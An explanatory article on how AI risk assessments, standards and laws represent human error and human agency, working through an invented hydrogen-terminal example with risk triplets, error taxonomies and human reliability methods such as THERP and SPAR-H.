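# How AI risk assessments represent human error and human agency

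## What do "human error" and "human agency" mean in a risk assessment?

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to build, run or change it. Engineers have assessed nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works this way for decades, and developers, regulators and operators now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The people considered in these assessments build the system, run it, check its output, sometimes misuse it, and live with the results. Analysts often describe these people's role as human error, meaning an action or omission that departs from what someone intended, required or expected. There is less agreement on how to include human agency, which is people's capacity to form purposes, judge a situation, choose among actions and revise them.

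An example shows the difficulty. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a terminal where ships take on liquid hydrogen as fuel. An AI system predicts whether escaping gas will exceed its lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn, within 200 seconds. A warning gives control room operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown starts. Suppose the system predicts no danger and recommends carrying on. The operator accepts the recommendation, but the prediction is wrong and the emergency shutdown starts.

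One analyst writes that the operator failed to compare the prediction with the gas detectors. Another writes that the model missed a release it was built to detect, and that the display did not show how uncertain the prediction was. A third writes that the terminal relied on operator review as a safeguard, and that this safeguard failed. All three accounts can be true of the same few minutes. The first analyst compares the events with the operating manual, the second with the software specification, and the third with the terminal's safety plan.

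*Human error and models of behaviour* (Massaiu, 2006) separates describing an action from judging it an error, explaining its causes and assigning responsibility. Observers can record that an operator opened a valve at a certain moment and that a pollutant escaped. Calling the action an error requires a standard, for instance that the valve should have stayed shut. Explaining it requires causes, such as that the operator reached for a neighbouring valve, the switches sat close together and the lighting was poor. Responsibility is a further judgement, and in this example it falls on the design of the workplace. In a parallel example, a driver passes a red light at night in a rain shower and has to pay the fine.

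The choice of standard affects every figure about human error. Massaiu reports a review of incident surveys in which the estimated share of incidents involving human error ranged from about 20% to 80%. The surveys covered different industries and counted different stages of work, but he argues that estimates would still diverge within one industry and one group of workers, because researchers do not agree on what the term means. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, also find no universal definition. One definition they cite refers to any significant deviation from an "established, required, or expected standard" of performance, but these standards can differ. If everyone at the terminal accepts the predictions without checking, an operator who does the same meets colleagues' expectations while violating the manual. An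 analyst who knows the outcome can also easily find some standard that the operator failed to meet.

### Risk, hazard and barrier

The traditional engineering definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer forms a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩ of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk is the whole set:

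R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the hydrogen terminal's AI system misses 1,000 dangerous releases in 10 million transfers. Operators notice 100 of these unaided and pause the transfer. In the other 900 they follow the prediction, and the automatic shutdown then works 99 times in 100.

| Scenario after a missed release | Cases per 10 million transfers | Consequence | Cases at least this bad |
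|---|---|---|---|
| Operator notices and pauses | 100 | Short delay | 1,000 |
| Operator follows the prediction, shutdown works | 891 | Costly stoppage | 900 |
| Operator follows the prediction, shutdown fails | 9 | Flammable cloud, possible deaths | 9 |

Adding up the last column row by row from the bottom gives the points of what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it reduces the curve to one number. A one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing €10 million both come to €1,000, but few people would regard them as the same risk. The table represents the operator's behaviour as a human error probability, the 900 cases in 1,000. Estimating such probabilities is a separate discipline.

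Kaplan and Garrick make two refinements that matter for new technology. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief expressed as a number. For an AI system with a short operating history, most of the p's will be beliefs. They also add a scenario called "other" to the list, to cover whatever the analyst has not thought of. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current engineering textbook, still teaches that entry.

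Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little in a liner. A narrower definition of hazard suits AI better. It is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as hydrogen above its flammability limit with a possible spark nearby. This definition fits because a prediction model harms nobody until someone connects it to pumps and valves.

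A safety barrier is any technical or human measure put in place to stop a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. The automatic shutdown and the operator are both barriers, and the operator can also trigger others by hand. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. They also treat risk as relative to the observer. In their example, a man whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake would have said beforehand that reaching inside was safe. An operator who has never heard about the model's blind spots may likewise fail to see the risk.

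The operator, the model, the shutdown valves and the company that writes the schedule form a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations and technology that analysts study as a whole because their interaction determines the outcome. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a minor sensor glitch that disturbs the output of an AI system the operator already slightly doubts. Either problem might be harmless alone, but together they can lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. An analyst who examines the parts one at a time may miss this risk.

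### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most safety specialists describe individual acts using the psychologist James Reason's vocabulary. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separates unsafe acts into errors and procedural violations. His classification further divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes.

A slip is an error in carrying out a sound plan, as when the operator means to press "hold" but presses "continue", the button next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the operator decides to compare the prediction with the gas detectors, takes a phone call, and forgets. A mistake is a flaw in the plan itself. For example, the operator relies on the model as intended, believing that it takes the wind into account, but it has no wind data. In a violation, the operator knowingly breaks a rule, such as by skipping the required comparison because another ship is waiting.

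On a video recording these might all look alike, since the transfer continues in each case. Only the operator's intentions separate them, and Massaiu sees a problem with relying on intentions. Reason's working definition of error refers to a failure to achieve an intended outcome, but doesn't specify whether the intention is the actor's or someone else's. If only the actor's counts, analysts depend largely on people's own sense of having gone wrong. If the organisation's counts, errors are harder to distinguish from violations, because a person can break a rule they never knew existed, or one the whole shift stopped following years ago. Some violations also serve safety better than the rule does. For example, an operator who has orders to follow the AI system, but sees frost forming on a pipe joint and stops the transfer anyway, has committed a violation even though they may have done their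 job well.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen analyzed human error by looking at how people control their actions. He distinguished three levels of control, and the boundaries between them shift with training and attention.

Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. A reviewer who clears hundreds of AI-generated alerts a day may work this way, reaching for "dismiss" before starting to deliberate. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule learned from experience or instructions, such as "if the model's confidence is above 90%, accept". Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. If the prediction and the gas detectors contradict each other in a way that no procedure covers, the operator has to reason from an understanding of how the gas and the model behave, and test plans mentally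 before acting.

The computer scientist Chris Johnson lists typical failures at each level. Skill-based errors come from ordinary variability in performance. Rule-based errors occur when people misread a situation, choose the wrong rule or recall a rule incorrectly. Knowledge-based errors come from incomplete or incorrect knowledge. Reason's slips and lapses belong mainly to the skill-based level, and his mistakes mainly to the other two.

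People can also use the same indication differently at different levels. A confidence score of 92% may be a cue that triggers the "accept" rule, or it may be evidence to reason about, and switching from one use to the other is hard. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge through an emergency procedure written for the accidents the designers had anticipated. A colleague said the crew were still trying to determine which procedure applied, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

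### From "user error" to "use error"

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards for electrical equipment, uses the term "use error" in *Medical devices* (2015), its standard for designing medical devices that people can use safely. The standard, usually cited by its number, 62366-1, defines a use error as a user's action, or lack of action, that leads to a result different from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The committee preferred this term to "user error" and "human error" because those terms suggest carelessness, whereas the committee considered poor interface design to be the direct cause much more often. Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, interpret the choice as a way of teaching designers to accept responsibility for usability.

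The definition of use error covers only what a person does or fails to do. In IEC's example, a patient misreads a glucose meter, concludes that their blood sugar is too high when it is too low, and injects insulin, which leads to a coma. The injection is the use error, and the misreading is a cause of it. A use error also has no severity of its own. Reading 140 as 141 might do no harm, while reading it as 240 would.

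AI outputs are hard to classify under this scheme. IEC excludes results caused by a device malfunction. But a model specified to catch nine in ten dangerous releases is working to specification when it misses the tenth, so a manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the operator who followed the output committed the use error. The definition used by the US Food and Drug Administration, which Today's Medical Developments reproduces, supports the opposite conclusion because it requires an action different from the one the manufacturer expected. Under that wording, an operator who accepts a prediction as the manufacturer expected commits no use error, however bad the outcome.

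Strigini and Gadala accept the argument against blaming users but worry that the standards shift the blame to interface designers and draw attention away from other causes. For example, people may ignore a warning because they have seen many false alarms. A designer who responds by making the warning more conspicuous could make the problem worse.

The standard also has a category for deliberate conduct, "abnormal use", which covers sabotage, recklessness and conscious disregard of safety information. When a participant in a usability test does something wrong, the use is classed as abnormal if an interview afterwards shows that the person understood the proper use and chose to act against it. IEC's examples of recklessness include users who make their own decision about risk and benefit. This is a reasonable limit on what a manufacturer can control through an interface, but it also means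 that a user's independent judgement enters the analysis mainly as misconduct.

### Agency and the four roles

The psychologist Albert Bandura put that independent judgement at the centre of his account of behaviour. He defined being an agent as intentionally influencing one's own functioning and circumstances, and he described four features of agency. Intentionality means that people form intentions along with plans for carrying them out. Forethought means that they set goals, anticipate the effects of their actions, and use those expectations to guide what they do. Self-regulation, which Bandura called self-reactiveness, means that they hold their conduct to their own standards while they act. For example, an operator might slow down after noticing that they have accepted thirty model outputs in a row without checking them. Self-reflection means that people examine their own thinking and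 aims, as when the same operator wonders after the shift whether they understand the model well enough to rely on it. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, Bandura (2017) lists only three properties and includes making action plans under forethought.

A person can exercise agency while making an error. The operator who wrongly believed the model had wind data was still planning and thinking ahead, and the same capacities allow a person to notice and correct the mistake. Rasmussen, whose work served engineers trying to predict human performance, likewise maintained that people actively select their goals and seek the information they need, rather than acting as simple input-output devices.

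A person can therefore hold four roles in an assessment, and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets have an obvious place for three of them. As a cause of harm, the operator is part of a scenario, for example by pressing the wrong button. As a barrier, the operator changes the probabilities by catching some of the releases that the model misses. As a party exposed to harm, the operator belongs among the consequences, along with the ship's crew and anyone who lives near the terminal. The triplets have no obvious place for the fourth role, the operator as an agent with their own purposes. Operators may agree among themselves to double-check every prediction on windy nights, refuse to run transfers with a model they distrust, or start using the predictions to schedule maintenance, which nobody designed them for. Such decisions can add or remove scenarios, as well as change the probabilities of existing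 ones.

One person often holds several roles at once. The patient with the glucose meter both caused the harm and suffered it. They were also the last barrier against it and the only person in a position to doubt the number on the display. They owned the meter so that they could get on with their life.

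## Where do people appear in AI risk assessments?

Researchers have counted how often published assessments treat people as the cause of harm, one of the four roles. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 risks from 74 lists and classifications of AI risks. The first version of the database, which is hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was released in August 2024 and held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

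The repository's causal taxonomy classifies each risk under three headings. "Entity" is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. "Intent" is whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the risk arises before or after end users get the system. Each heading has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases. The team could classify 1,480 of the risks this way. In the supplementary tables, it attributes 38% to humans, 42% to AI systems and 20% to "other" (the main text gives 21%).

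About 23% of the classified risks are harms that people cause intentionally, and only about 9% are harms that people cause unintentionally. The pattern reverses for AI systems, with about 20% unintentional and 8% intentional. When a person causes harm in these lists, it is usually someone acting deliberately, such as a fraudster or a hacker, and much less often an operator who presses the wrong button.

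These percentages are shares of listed risks and provide little information about accidents. The repository records neither likelihood nor severity, so a rare catastrophe and a daily nuisance each count as one entry. Some source documents are based on real events, such as an analysis of 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, but the most common method their writers described was a literature review. The 9% is therefore compatible with the higher shares Massaiu reports from incident surveys.

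The wording of the source also affects the result, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as it was originally presented. The entity is human if the risk is described as developers choosing poor training data, but probably AI if it is described as a system picking up biases from incomplete data, even though somebody chose that data too. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where needed, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would code the risks the same way.

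The risk that an operator accepts a wrong prediction at the hydrogen terminal would belong under "other", which includes risks from human-AI interaction. But that category also holds entries too vague to assign to either humans or AI, so its 21% share overstates the attention interactions receive. Slattery and colleagues found that existing taxonomies rarely theorised these interactions explicitly, and they acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies the way many harms arise.

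The team suggests that regulators could address risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements, and those attributed to AI through technical standards. But use errors often have technical remedies, such as moving two buttons apart, and regulators who relied on this simplified division would miss them.

People exposed to harm appear in the repository's second taxonomy, which sorts risks into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Its 24 subdomains include over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency. The repository contains little about people as barriers to harm because it catalogues risks, not safeguards.

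### What standards and laws ask of people

People have a larger role in *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", NIST makes senior leaders responsible for an organisation's culture and recommends documentation partly because it can "improve human review processes". These managers and reviewers set up the barriers, and some also serve as barriers themselves.

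In an appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST distinguishes between systems that decide alone, systems that defer to a human expert, and systems that give a human decision maker a second opinion. It cautions that in some perceptual tasks, the AI can amplify a person's biases until the two together decide worse than either would alone, though a better arrangement can lead them to decide better together. NIST also recognises that analysts can lose necessary context when they quantify human behaviour. It presents these points as matters for further research, and the appendix doesn't include a method for estimating how often a reviewer will catch a mistake.

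NIST's companion document on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) lists risks that the technology creates or makes worse. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the person is an attacker. Another, called "Human-AI Configuration" in the final version of July 2024, includes users' emotional attachment to a system, excessive reliance on it, and aversion to using it. A user can therefore become a source of risk by trusting the output too much or too little.

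The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. International product safety standards use nearly the same definition, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces to ISO/IEC Guide 51. Three of the Act's articles show what people are expected to do.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. These include risks from its intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers must therefore anticipate that people may cause harm. They should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain. They should also give the organisations using the system information and, where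 appropriate, training.

Misuse is hard to foresee. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that designers cannot predict or control every way people will use a product, and gives the example of chatbot users who hold very long conversations, in which the model's safety training becomes less effective. The essay borrows a better idea from the car industry, where manufacturers have to account for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle whether or not the contract forbids it.

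Article 14 covers human oversight, the assignment of people to monitor an AI system and intervene when it may cause harm. The provider must build a high-risk system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss problems that the automation did not flag. People act as barriers to harm in this article, but their power to refuse the system's output is closer to agency than anything in Article 9.

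Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, made providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them responsible for giving their staff sufficient "AI literacy" from February 2025. In its draft of a later amendment, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such literacy.

That amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. Articles 9 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

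ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on a general risk standard, ISO 31000, whose principles include human and cultural factors. But Flehmig and colleagues found no expression in the AI guidance for evaluating how people, technology and organisations together affect safety. An analyst could describe the safety culture at the hydrogen terminal but would have no way to include it in the risk calculation.

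People appear most clearly as having their own purposes in rules about consultation. The Knight essay cites 2024 guidance that required US federal agencies to involve affected groups in designing AI systems, including choosing safeguards. The guidance listed possible methods but let agencies decide how to do this. Still, people who can argue for a different safeguard take part in the assessment in a way they could not if it only scored their exposure.

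### People in the equations

Some formal models reduce risk to one quantity. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period. The analyst multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of single-number summary.

People affect the risk estimates in *CENTRY*, even though the model has no separate term for them. The probabilities depend on how the system interacts with its setting, and one failure may hurt some users more than others. If two terminals ran identical prediction software, one with a veteran crew and the other with new recruits, the model would allow for a different risk at each.

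Dan Hendrycks, a US researcher on AI safety, separates out two such terms. Flehmig and colleagues reproduce his equation from a 2024 textbook:

Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h stands for a hazardous event, and Σ means adding up the results for all such events. Probability and severity mainly describe the hazard. Exposure describes how much contact people have with it, and vulnerability describes how easily it harms them. On a wet floor, exposure rises with the number of people who walk across, and vulnerability is higher for someone with brittle bones.

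In the invented hydrogen terminal example, operators noticed 100 of 1,000 missed releases, and 9 flammable clouds formed in 10 million transfers. Suppose four people stand on the quay during each transfer, and a cloud would kill half of the unprotected people it reached. The expected number of deaths is then 9 × 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 18 per 10 million transfers. If three of the four people wait indoors, exposure drops to 1 and expected deaths drop to 4.5. If all four stay outside in clothing that halves their vulnerability, expected deaths drop to 9.

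If the clothing stays in the cupboard but the operators get better at their job and notice 500 of the missed releases, they follow the wrong prediction in only the other 500 cases. The automatic shutdown fails in 5 of those, and the expected deaths fall from 18 to 10. The equation has explicit terms for the people whom the gas might kill, but it represents the operators who stop the gas from spreading only through P(h), so their improvement appears only as a lower probability.

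Hendrycks intended the equation as an aid to thinking more than as an exact formula. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika, gives an earlier version in which the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They illustrate it with a driver, who can slow down to reduce the hazard, take safer roads to reduce exposure, or wear a seatbelt to reduce vulnerability. An extended version also divides by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. The driver's decisions change every term in the driving example, but the equation has no term for the decisions themselves.

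Flehmig and colleagues try to fill the gap with a multiplier they call socio-technical alignment, which runs from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means a poor fit increases it. The human component covers operators' competence, relevant knowledge and trust in the system. Without the multiplier, adding an AI monitor and a check on input data at the terminal normally lowers the calculated risk, because fewer wrong predictions get through. With the multiplier, an analyst also has to ask whether the operators understand the additions.

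The proposal raises the right questions, but it does not yet produce a measurement. Flehmig and colleagues leave open the function that combines the three components, so two analysts could score the same terminal 0.8 and 1.3. The proposal also treats operators as a set of attributes to score, so even excellent reasons for distrusting the model would look much like a poor fit.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

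Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind many safety studies of nuclear plants, has long included operators' actions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two main diagrams. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial event and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. The operator and the shutdown at the hydrogen terminal form a small event tree, with one branching point for each. In both diagrams, the analyst can treat a person much like a valve, as something that works or fails with a certain probability.

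*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method needs changes for general-purpose AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network does not divide into parts like that, and it may also develop ways of failing that nobody included in the analysis. The paper compares the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

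Their framework therefore begins with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge, tools, and access. Assessors trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Broad bands are a sensible choice where no failure records exist, since nobody has the knowledge to justify a precise probability.

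People appear in this design most obviously as the members of society harmed at the end of the pathways and as the people who make the estimates. They can also appear along the pathways, because the framework covers interactions between AI systems and the people and institutions around them. But the search for hazards starts from what the AI system can do. Wisakanto and colleagues emphasise that a system may adapt and find a new route to failure. Operators adapt too, and may find a shortcut that defeats a safeguard or prevent harm in a way the designers never considered. Analysts would have to look for those possibilities deliberately.

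### The attacker

In models of misuse, the person is usually an attacker. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as "a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability", and the attacker supplies that intent. The analyst writes a scenario in which someone with a given level of skill tries to cause harm, then divides the attempt into steps and estimates how much an AI system would help with each.

In a hypothetical four-step cyberattack, a beginner has a 50% chance of completing the first step, then 10%, 20% and 50% chances of completing the others if each previous step succeeds. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, so 1,000 attempts a year would produce about 5 successful attacks. If an AI assistant raises the chance of completing the second step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 0.025 and the number of successful attacks to about 25. The beginner's lack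 of skill had protected potential victims, and the AI assistant removed part of that protection. An expert who could already complete the second step 90% of the time would gain very little from the assistant.

The number of attempts can also change. If the assistant makes the attack look so easy that people attempt it twice as often, the expected total becomes 50. The number of attempts depends on what people want, because someone has to decide to attack, choose a target, and try again or give up after a failure. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an established cybersecurity method, represents these decisions as a rate called threat event frequency, which it combines with the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss.

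Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity methods of this kind assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable. These methods do not account for an AI system whose abilities change quickly, or one that carries out the attack itself. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. Analysts can update the network after a new capability test or a reported incident, but they still need experts to supply many of the starting probabilities, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

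*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concludes that nobody has yet settled which available method of risk modelling is best. This is a problem for developers in Europe, because the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks makers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as attacks with biological weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI systems. It gives little attention to mistakes caused by tired reviewers or confusing screens.

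The documents and models compare as follows.

| Assessment | Main roles given to people | Operative words or terms | Room for people's own purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Cause, exposed party | "Human", "AI", "Other" | Mostly as intentional harm |
| NIST framework | Barrier, manager | "human review processes" | Leaders shape the culture |
| NIST generative AI profile | Cause, exposed party | "Human-AI Configuration" | Mostly as misuse |
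| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who need knowledge | "AI literacy" | Indirect |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Cause, exposed party | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Only as behaviour to anticipate |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Barrier | "automation bias" | Overseers may reject an output or stop the system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Influence on risk | Human and cultural factors | No term in a calculation |
| Hendrycks's equation | Exposed party | Exposure, vulnerability | None |
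| Probabilistic assessment for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Exposed party, link in a pathway | Pathways from system to society | Depends on the assessor |
| Misuse scenarios | Cause | Skill, attempts, chance of success | The attacker's goal |

### Do assessments rely too heavily on people?

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that current approaches rely too much on humans as "the ultimate barrier for safe AI deployment". They say this reliance assumes that human oversight and meaningful control are possible and feasible. Companies in their industry have to plan for fires, explosions and large spills, and they define each safety-critical task for a particular installation, so a general instruction to keep a human in charge would seem inadequate to people who work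 there.

Their evidence is also thin for a charge against AI risk management as a whole. They cite two papers, one by Enqvist and the other by Kyriakou and Otterbacher, both about human oversight as a requirement. They also criticise NIST for nearly the opposite fault, a "vast matrix with hundreds of entries" that a company would struggle to apply. If NIST's guidance is that extensive, it must offer more than human review.

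Several documents discuss the weaknesses of human oversight, so it would be unfair to say that they assume a perfect overseer. NIST's appendix warns that a person and an AI system can perform worse together than apart, and its generative AI profile lists over-reliance as a risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. Flehmig and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Nagbøl and others that considers the interface and the user's competence, but they criticise it for leaving out the organisation.

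The word "ultimate" is also questionable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts safer design ahead of information and training, and the Act has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. At the hydrogen terminal, an automatic shutdown backs up the operator. The criticism hardly applies to misuse models, in which the most prominent person is trying to cause the harm.

The criticism is stronger against how Article 14 handles automation bias, the tendency it names for overseers to trust a system too readily. The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, so the remedy depends partly on the attention of the same person who may be biased. Experiments are needed to show whether such a person can catch an AI system's mistakes, and the article does not set a minimum success rate. NIST asks organisations to assess and document their oversight processes,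 but it sets no rate either. A company could appoint a trained operator, explain automation bias, install a stop button, and still not know whether that operator would notice 100 of the 1,000 missed releases or 900.

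## How does an analyst put a number on human error?

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at defined tasks. The estimate for each task is a human error probability, the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The invented figure for the hydrogen terminal was 900 in 1,000. A real terminal is unlikely to have a record of 1,000 missed releases, so an analyst has to estimate the probability from a description of the work.

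*Human Reliability Analysis* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011) traces the field to the risk assessments done as the United States developed nuclear energy in the 1960s. The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. Later methods changed many details, but the basic procedure is much the same.

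The analyst first breaks the task into steps. At the terminal, the operator has to read the prediction, compare it with the gas detectors, recognise that the two conflict, and press "hold". The analyst looks up a base probability of failure for each step, then adjusts it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or a poor display that raise or lower the probability. The analyst then adjusts for dependence, which is how much one failure makes another more likely. For example, an operator who is too distracted to read the prediction properly may also misread the detectors.

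Finally, the analyst combines the error probabilities for the steps. Suppose the operator fails to make the comparison 3 times in 100 and, after making it, fails to press "hold" 1 time in 1,000. The chance of failing at either step is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001, or about 0.031. The analyst then inserts this result in the fault tree or event tree for the whole plant.

This procedure is better suited to what Swain called errors of omission, in which someone leaves out a required action, than to errors of commission, in which someone does something wrong or unnecessary. A list of required steps shows the analyst every action an operator could omit, but not the other actions an operator might take, including inventive ones.

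### From base probabilities to multipliers

THERP takes a lot of work because the analyst has to examine each small step. In 1985 the British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced a quicker method called HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few generic descriptions, each with its own base probability, and then chooses from a list of conditions that make errors more likely. A shortage of time, for example, can multiply the probability by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5.

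SPAR-H, which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is simpler still. Its manual, published in 2005, gives only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier.

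Suppose that one night at the hydrogen terminal, a ship at the next berth breaks a mooring line, several gas detectors disagree, and the operator can see their readings only on a separate, cluttered screen. The AI system wrongly predicts that the transfer is safe. To estimate how likely the operator is to miss a hydrogen release, the analyst starts with the base probability of a diagnosis error, 0.01. The SPAR-H manual gives multipliers of 5 for extreme stress, 5 for a highly complex diagnosis and 10 for a poor interface. Together they multiply the base probability by 250, which gives 2.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

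When three or more factors make performance worse, the manual therefore tells analysts to use a correction, in which M is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = (base × M) / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

HEP = (0.01 × 250) / (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49 ≈ 0.72

The correction has the same effect as multiplying the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 250 gives odds of 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250/349, again about 0.72.

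In the terminal's event tree, the operator would now follow about 716 of 1,000 wrong predictions. The automatic shutdown fails once in 100 times, so about 7 flammable clouds would form. If the company clearly displays the detector readings beside the prediction, the interface multiplier falls to 1. Only two adverse factors remain, so the analyst uses the simple product, 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, and expects two or three clouds. If the company instead reduces the operator's stress to a normal level and leaves the screen as it is, the result is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, or five clouds. By this calculation, it is better to fix the screen first.

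That advice depends on 10 being the right multiplier for a poor interface and 5 for extreme stress. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) found that the method's main documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Most of them go back to THERP.

The estimate also depends on the analyst's choice of rating, which can be difficult when the system uses AI. The manual has a separate rating for missing or misleading interfaces, with a multiplier of 50. A confident but wrong prediction is misleading, but the display may be showing the model's output exactly as its designers intended. For the same screen, an analyst who chooses 50 gets an error probability of about 0.93, while one who considers the interface normal gets 0.25.

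### Putting the situation first

By the 1990s, some specialists thought that adjusting a base probability was the wrong way to begin. *New methods for human reliability analysis* describes how real accidents differed markedly in character from the results of conventional analyses. The newer methods it covers, often called second-generation methods, treat the context in which people work as critical and include ways to search for situations where people are likely to fail.

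One of these methods was CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine general working conditions and uses the ratings to judge how much control people are likely to have over what they are doing. Hollnagel described four modes of control, from "strategic", in which people plan ahead, to "scrambled", in which their next action is close to random. Each mode has a range of error probabilities, so the analyst assesses the situation before estimating the chance of any particular slip.

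The NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to address errors of commission. Analysts look for ways an accident could depart from its expected course and mislead a competent crew. They call the combination of plant conditions and influences on the crew in such a case an "error-forcing context". Experts then estimate the probabilities, because a table of standard values would not cover such specific circumstances.

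In *Human errors of commission revisited*, Ed Dougherty, a US risk analyst who had called for a second generation of methods in 1990, tested this idea against a leak of cooling water at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in July 1992. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, and two other gauges were on a back panel where the crew could not see them. The crew believed the reactor had enough cooling, so they turned off two of three emergency pumps. A technical adviser found that the gauges disagreed. But it was a holiday weekend, the adviser came from another team, and the supervisor believed the panel operator he usually worked with.

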